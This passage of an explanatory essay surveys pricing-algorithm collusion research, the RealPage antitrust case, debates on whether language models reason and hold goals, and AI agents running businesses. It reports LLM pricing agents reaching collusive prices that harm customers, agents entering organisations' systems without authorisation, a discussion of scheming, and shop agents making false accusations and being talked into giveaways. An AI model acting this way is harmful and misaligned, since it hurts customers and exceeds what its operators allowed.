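The newest simulations make that hard to maintain. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze their tables and looked for the punishment scheme. They reproduced the original findings. Prices averaged about 1.78, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.93 under monopoly. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival responded and prices recovered, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

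Then they forced a program to *raise* its price. The rival responded with the same kind of price war, as other researchers had already found. A rule could in theory punish every departure from the usual price, but it would be strange for a cartel to retaliate against a member for charging more. The recovery was also weaker evidence than it had seemed. In nine pairs out of ten, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same resting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 rounds rather than five.

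Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each program against a scripted opponent that keeps its price high until a rival undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. A program could keep earning high profits against this opponent just by leaving its own price unchanged, but 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most damaging result is that playing the best possible reply to a partner's frozen table would increase a program's profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from not playing the best reply at 0.2%, and concluded that there was very little scope for exploiting the programs. The two figures apparently measure different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the older one as covering a single price change, after which the program returns to its learned pricing, while theirs covers a whole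 sequence of changes. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best sequence fell to 10.4%.

So the programs keep prices high mainly because they have stopped experimenting and never discover what a well-planned departure from the usual price would earn. This supports the blogger's argument more than learned collusion would have, because it shows that two programs relying on tables of past payoffs can overcharge customers without a plan, a working threat, or any special skill at setting prices. But the high prices are fragile. Pairing frozen programs with ones they hadn't trained with wiped out 80% of the price increase, and a rival that could plan against a frozen table would profit by departing from the usual price, much as Wang's attackers benefited from studying a frozen copy of KataGo.

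All of this concerns small tables in one simulated market. It doesn't settle whether larger neural networks learn real threats.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let economists look for the effect outside a simulation. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing of the kind it would cause. Most of these changes came at around the time the software became widely available.

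A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a better manager. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by the company's headquarters to predict adoption by the individual station, since the headquarters' decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

Margins (the price minus the station's costs) rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competition. Assad and colleagues found in their 2020 working paper that, in markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. If the margin had been 10 cents a litre, drivers would pay an extra 2.8 cents a litre.

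This pattern fits software that softens competition, which is how Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, interpret it. It is hard to explain if the software just helps a station judge what its customers will pay, because a station without competitors or a lone adopter should then benefit too. The study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Its evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't examine it to see whether it had learned to punish price cuts, had stopped experimenting, or was following a rule someone wrote.

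### Language models that set prices

The objection about time doesn't apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each firm in a market closely modelled on Calvano's. They ran it for 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. In each round the model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or say that its competitor was a program.

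The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the maximum. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competition law. The second version added no new information, because models given the first version answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more.

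Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the models' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars, and ran it again. Prices were substantially higher. The warnings are so rare that they can hardly explain the whole effect, and Fish and colleagues call them one contributing factor.

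The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the competing firms use different pricing programs. Other researchers had language models with a persistent memory run firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. The models divided the markets between them without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) later set out to replicate this work.

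Some businesses have begun to use this technology to set real prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Their use of these tools doesn't show that any of them charges collusive prices.

### RealPage and the pooling of rivals' data

Software can also raise prices by using competitors' private data, which has little to do with learning. In the simulations, each firm runs its own program and sees only its rival's prices. RealPage, a Texas company, sold rent-setting software to competing landlords, and the software used one landlord's private data to recommend rents to another. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), this data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

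The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up, and to meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. It alleged that RealPage and its customers talked about a rising tide that raises all ships. None of this requires a program to discover anything by trial and error. RealPage's models estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply or a current one to renew, and people decided to pool the data and add the guardrails.

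Tenants began suing after ProPublica investigated the software in 2022. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. It announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

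That settlement included no penalty for RealPage and no finding of wrongdoing, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the settlement a green light for algorithmic price-fixing. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

Renters did better in their own lawsuit, in which a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with RealPage and dozens of landlords in October 2026. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) warned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The money is for people who rented in buildings covered by a RealPage licence between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan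 and Hausfeld (2026). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right.

Other cases have continued. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, agreed to pay several states $7 million. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement in May, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The District of Columbia has since reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, Law360 reported in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

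### What the law can reach

American antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors. Landlords who send private data to the same company have made an agreement with that company, which prosecutors can challenge. If two firms' pricing programs separately learn to keep prices high, there is no agreement to challenge, and the firms may not know it has happened.

The state laws passed in 2025 are also aimed mainly at shared software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is defined as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. New York's law applies only to housing and restricts landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that gathers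 and analyses information from several owners. As enacted, neither law clearly covers two firms that each build their own pricing program that tracks the other's public prices.

The RealPage settlement leaves a similar gap. The company's software can still use public information, and Calvano's programs needed only a rival's public price.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which they can't do with a human executive. The tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show what to look for, including whether the program's prices fall when it meets an unfamiliar rival. Breaking up a pair of programs that were still learning would lower prices only for a while, because the programs could settle on high prices again. Companies may also find it harder to plead ignorance. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, told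 antitrust lawyers this year that "'The model did it' is not compliance," according to Fish and colleagues.

### Who took the profit

In all of these cases, the money went to the firms. According to prosecutors cited by ProPublica, one landlord told RealPage that it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. A Q-learning program uses profit only as the reward, r, in its update rule, which changes one cell of a table. It has no account to hold money, so it can't buy a faster computer or pay anyone to leave it switched on.

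The firms also set the program's goal, supplied the computers and could have withdrawn them at any time, but they had a strong reason not to. If the software caused the higher margins in the German figures, as it seems to have, a station that dropped it could lose the extra margin for both itself and its competitor. As long as the software raises profits, this incentive protects it about as well as a survival instinct would.

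When these programs keep prices high, they harm customers, who pay more and can't turn the software off. The programs don't dominate the firms that own them, and they don't need to drive competitors out of business, because the competitors profit too. Customers can sometimes go elsewhere, but that helps less when the other sellers use the same software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

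## Large language models: whether they lack reasoning and goals

A pricing table clearly doesn't reason, but it is much harder to tell whether a language model does. The blogger mostly has language models in mind when calling AI a primitive learner. If they can reason and pursue goals, their success is poor evidence of what a system without those abilities could do.

### How a language model learns

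Developers first train a language model to predict text. They give it part of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and changes each candidate's score in proportion to

y − p

where p is the probability the model gave that token, and y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.1. The procedure raises the score for "Paris" in proportion to 0.4, lowers the score for "Lyon" in proportion to 0.1, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to match.

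This is the same kind of error correction as r − V in the pigeon's rule, so the blogger's comparison has some basis. But a pigeon's pecks determine whether it gets grain, while the model's prediction doesn't change the next word of a finished text.

Crair mistakenly writes that early models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from data that people had labelled. The models learned to predict the next word in text written by people, and nobody had to label that text because it already contained the right answers. Companies could therefore train on huge amounts of text without paying anyone to label it, which is a large part of why the method could use so much computing power.

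At a later stage, as Crair describes, people rate a model's answers and developers use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. One common method makes the tokens in the two right attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those in the six wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a refined form of this method. Models trained this way write out long workings before they answer, and companies call them reasoning models.

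At this stage the model's own output does determine its reward, as with the pigeon. But a simple training rule can produce a system that plans, as it did with Bush's Sokoban agent.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton told Crair by email that talk of "reasoning" in language models was "marketing". He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

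Sutton's main complaint is that language models imitate people. He says they predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen if you do something. People have such models, but he doesn't accept that copying what people say produces one. He also argues that language models make no real predictions about what will follow their own words, because the network doesn't change when a user replies in an unexpected way.

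Patel answered that predicting trillions of words of internet text requires some model of the world behind them. A language model will also predict a user's reply if asked. When working on a maths problem, it may identify that its approach is failing and switch to another.

Patel and Sutton were partly arguing about different things. Patel was describing what a model can do with the text in its context window, while Sutton wanted a lasting change in the network. A model that abandons a failed proof has responded to something unexpected, but it normally retains nothing from this in the next conversation unless someone has saved a note.

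They disagreed more sharply about goals, which Sutton regards as the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting a token doesn't change the world. Patel then argued that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, saying "there they can have a goal to find the proof". But he thought mathematics was a special case, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is like ordinary planning, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

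This concession is significant because Sutton's argument that there is no right thing to say applies to the first stage of training, where the model only predicts text. It doesn't apply to a model that is also rewarded for correct proofs or working programs.

Sutton has since started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. He therefore has a commercial reason to criticise language models, though he held these views long before. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but said fluent language is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He still objects that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while people are using it. Javed mentioned an exception, the coding company Cursor, which updates its autocomplete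 model from its users' behaviour. Cursor pools data from many people, because naively updating on one example at a time can destroy what the network has already learned.

Sutton also claimed that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he expected someone to find an odd counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero looks like one, because it learned to predict the results of moves in board games and Atari games and searched through those predictions to choose what to do. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is harder to refute.

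None of this supports the blogger, who presents AI as an enormous pigeon, because Sutton complains that the leading AI systems aren't enough like a pigeon. He considers a system without goals to be merely "a behaving system" and not intelligent. By his standards, a pigeon has something that a chatbot lacks, because it acts to get grain and learns from the result. Sutton doesn't object to trial and error itself. Crair quotes a paper in which Sutton, Silver and others argue that trial and error is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence, including language.

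### Apple's four puzzles

Sutton argued from how language models learn. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead gave the models puzzles and raised the difficulty until the models failed. They chose puzzles because many standard maths problems are on the internet, so a model may already have seen the answers.

The most discussed of their puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

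In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a line, and Blocks World, in which the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, let each model write up to 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles. On the hardest, the accuracy of both types fell to nearly zero.

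The reasoning models also began to write shorter workings as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. Even when the researchers included the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions, so that the model only had to follow it, it failed at about the same size.

Performance on one puzzle did not predict performance on another. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If they are right, this is their best evidence for the blogger's premise, because association also works best on familiar material.

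### What went wrong with the test

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. Its strongest point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple team marked models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles.

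Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Several models did very well when he asked instead for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. This shows that the models could state the method, but they may have remembered a program, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet.

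Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They argued that the length of the solutions could not explain the remaining failures, which came far too early. An eight-disk solution fits easily within the output limit, but the models typically went wrong at around move 40 of 255. They also rejected having models write programs as a fair test, because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

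A sudden collapse also doesn't necessarily show a failure to reason. If every move has to be right, a small, constant chance of error on each move is enough to cause the collapse.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99.9% accuracy per move | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

A clerk who copied out numbers with 99.9% accuracy would show the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that the clerk couldn't understand numbers.

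Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. At a constant rate, a model that typically makes its first error around move 40 errs about once every 40 moves, so it should get about half of its 31-move solutions wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of them right. The models seem to have become less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, even on the early moves.

Later that year, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the competing explanations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). So that the model didn't have to write a long answer, they asked for only a few moves at a time, then restarted it from the position it had reached. It still began to struggle at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without making progress.

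The results for River Crossing were very different. When the puzzles were limited to ones that have a solution, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, with every actor staying beside their own agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore agree only partly with each side. They conclude that Apple's River Crossing result was largely an artefact of the test, but that the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real.

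### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

Newer models do better, though unevenly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro did far better than the others on logic problems that involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions at once, solving them up to the sixth level. Every model failed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

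Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. Their own description of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this. They note that if each step is right with probability p, a solution of length L is perfect with probability of about pᴸ, which leads to a sharp collapse. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence of pattern matching, since a model with one general method for solving puzzles should not excel at one kind and fail at another of similar difficulty. But nobody has shown that the difficulty levels are comparable across puzzles.

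Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to get past the errors without a better model. They had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each call to a model just one move to make. For every move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other, and it threw out answers that were badly formatted or otherwise looked unreliable. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the vote picks the right move with probability

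1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99 and the system requires a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and the system would finish the whole puzzle without a mistake about a third of the time. A lead of four raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99% and takes just over four calls per move. Relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough for the system to finish with no errors.

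This helps the blogger more than anything in Apple's paper. A buyer with enough money can make an unreliable model reliable by asking it the same question several times. But this only works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also set out to test execution, so they supplied the division into steps, and most jobs don't come already divided into a million small questions.

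### Rhymes, games and theorems

Failure on a long puzzle is weak evidence about whether a model looks ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the first word of the next line, even though it writes one token at a time and could have looked for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word.

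The model was therefore choosing earlier words to suit a later one. As with Leela's chess network, this is good evidence of look-ahead but falls a little short of full planning. The model had more than one ending available, but the experiment doesn't establish that it compared how the different lines would turn out. Anthropic's researchers also got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their method can't show how common such look-ahead is.

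The 2026 results are more impressive and come from much stronger models than the ones Apple tested. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small games, all of which people can solve, without telling it the rules or the aim. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, according to the Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI-designed features to manage what the model keeps in view. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

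Even the lower score is hard to explain if the model doesn't predict consequences. A player who doesn't know the rules has to find out what each action does and then use that knowledge, which is close to what Sutton says language models can't do. Sutton could point out that the model's weights don't change during the game, but the model is still learning about the game in some other way.

AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch then corrected many errors and reissued the set with 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two sets aren't identical, but errors in the old one can explain only part of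 such a large rise.

These problems had known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics produced by a model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the rest may contain mistakes. Because the model isn't public, outsiders can't find out how often it failed. But a proof that passes the check is valid however the model found it, as long as the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

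The best language models have written proofs that nobody had written before, which they can't have copied, so they can reason about unfamiliar problems, at least in mathematics. This is consistent with Sutton's view, because in mathematics, as in Go, people supply the rules and the system only has to plan with them. His doubts about how language models would cope in a world whose rules they must learn for themselves are still reasonable, although results on the ARC-AGI-3 games have weakened them.

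### Whether the models have goals

A system could reason well without having goals, just as a calculator gives answers without having a goal for how people use them. Researchers have therefore tried to measure goals separately from ability.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it is given. For example, separate tests of measuring and stacking might suggest that a model could build a tower 80 centimetres high. If it stops at 50 when told to build the tallest tower it can, the shortfall isn't due to a lack of skill. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

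Behaviour alone may not reveal a system's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal could behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal. The paper therefore tests whether an agent still heads for the target when its surroundings change, and also examines the agent's internal representations. Bush's team did much the same with Sokoban, but a language model's possible goals are far more varied.

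A model's mistakes are another source of evidence. If it fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should keep failing in the same direction. If it has no stable goal, its failures should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put this into numbers by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the average answer, and variance is the spread of the answers around that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

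incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0, since all its error is bias. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an incoherence of 1, since its average is right and all its error is variance. One that alternates between 100 and 120 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 0.5.

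Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. This held for every task and leading model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so they doubt that scale alone will remove the incoherence.

This counts against picturing a language model as a schemer patiently pursuing its own ends, because taking lasting control would presumably require many actions directed at the same goal. But the measure compares separate runs, so a model that doggedly pursued a different wrong goal on each run would also count as incoherent. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer mistakes overall. Voting also removes scattered errors. If a company can divide a task into steps and compare the answers, it can use more computing power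 to make the results more coherent, as Meyerson's team did. Voting does not correct bias, and if the same wrong answer comes up most often, voting makes that answer more certain to be chosen.

Language models can have goals in the ordinary sense, but these usually last only as long as a task. An agent told to repair a program will try one fix, read the error message and try another. The user sets that goal, and the agent normally stops when the job ends. The user or the developer can stop it sooner by cutting off its access to the computers it runs on. Short-lived goals can still cause trouble, and in 2026 agents built on language models accessed real organisations' computer systems without authorisation.

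### "Human-like" and "reasoning"

On the evidence available in 2026, language models do reason, though still not as humans do. People who call AI a primitive learner tend to miss this distinction. The models' mix of strengths and weaknesses is very unlike a person's. Someone who could do research-level mathematics wouldn't have gone wrong in an 11-move river puzzle, as a reasoning model did in 2025, and would remember the next day what had worked. These weaknesses don't invalidate the proofs that models get right.

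The blogger's claim can be defended only if it distinguishes systems that don't think like people from systems that can't reason. A system that doesn't think like a person may still be able to dominate, and language models are good evidence that such a system can outperform people at difficult tasks. But the strongest language models are no longer examples of systems that can't reason, so evidence that such systems could dominate has to come from simpler programs, such as feed rankers and pricing tables.

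This makes the blogger's picture less accurate but no more comforting. People can no longer dismiss worries about AI on the grounds that it can't reason, at least in mathematics. Its lack of lasting goals of its own is a better reason not to worry, but that depends on people continuing to give it tasks that end.

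## Language models given money and a business to run

Since 2024, people have been giving language models money to run businesses, a task with no natural end. The models did not prosper immediately, which suggests that resources and an incentive are not enough for success.

### An investor's gift to a chatbot

Truth Terminal was a chatbot on X that posted crude jokes and musings about existence. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to the journalist Burt Helm. On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. He attached no conditions. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* says that the bot first asked about buying a yacht and, when Ayrey explained that it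 couldn't afford one, asked whether there were any cheaper yachts.

That October, the bot endorsed a new cryptocurrency token called GOAT. Traders rushed to buy it, and within about a week the total supply was worth nearly $300 million. The bot hadn't created the token, though many of the traders believed that an AI had invented a currency and made itself rich. Even Andreessen's firm attributes the token to an anonymous developer, although Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, say the gift sparked the bot's ambition to launch one. According to Protos, Ayrey has admitted that the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion.

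Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that the bot's public wallet held more than $500,000 at that point. That was equal to less than 0.2% of the token's market value, so nearly all of the new wealth belonged to other people. Index.vn, a weak source, reports that the wallet held $40 million six months after the gift. Whoever holds a wallet's private key can spend its contents, and there is no good evidence that Truth Terminal could spend anything without Ayrey.

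An investor supplied the money, a stranger made the token, and traders pushed up the price. The bot contributed publicity. The case shows that a program can attract money without a business plan, but not that it can do anything useful with it.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests how AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and put it in charge of a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model could search the web, email wholesalers, check its balance and write notes. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine, it had to instruct a second program that stood in for a human worker. The model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it needed the notes for anything older.

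The simulation gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales, and an elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall when the price rises. Suppose a machine normally sells ten cans a day at $2, each can costs the model $1, and every 1% added to the price loses 1.5% of sales. At $2.20 the machine sells 8.5 cans and makes a profit of $10.20 a day, up from $10. At $3 it sells 2.5 cans and makes $5. Sales also vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week. The model isn't told any of this and has to work it out from what customers buy.

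Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at what the model had paid for it. One person also played for five hours without preparation.

| Player | Average final score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
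| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 |

Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average, and all nine finished below that in at least one run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but that figure includes the stock it tended to accumulate. The human did about as well in cash alone.

Most of the failures began when the model told the worker to fill the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods were due later in the day, so the worker reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had collapsed, declared it closed, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened to sue a supplier over goods that had already arrived,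 and cut its deadline for repayment from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

These models could carry out each step of the job, but they lacked an accurate picture of the business and rarely corrected their mistakes about it. Running out of memory doesn't explain this well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory.

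Backlund and Petersson also varied the money, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the blogger's claim directly. GPT-4o mini needed some money to stay in business, and it sold far less when it started with only $100. It sold only slightly more when it started with $2,500, five times the usual amount, and results varied too much between runs for that difference to be meaningful. Removing the daily fee didn't increase sales either, because the model tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. The experiment used one weak model with five runs per condition, so the details may not hold for other models.

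### A shopkeeper trained to be helpful

Anthropic tried the same thing with a real shop in the spring of 2025. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, a small fridge with baskets on top, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees nicknamed it Claudius and messaged it on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

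Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and sold them at a loss. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, replying only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

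Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, letting people without a code claim the discount anyway, and giving away a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic suspects that the cause was Claude's training as a helpful assistant. Claudius's only incentive to make money was an instruction to do so. A sale brought it no training reward and didn't change its parameters, and it couldn't keep the money. If Anthropic is right, that instruction had to compete with habits that people had rewarded during training, and Claudius often hurt the business by following those habits, as one would expect of a trained pigeon.

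### Procedures, tools and bored customers

A follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which Claudius did much better. Anthropic moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before it ordered anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

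One of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, which Anthropic describes as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic.

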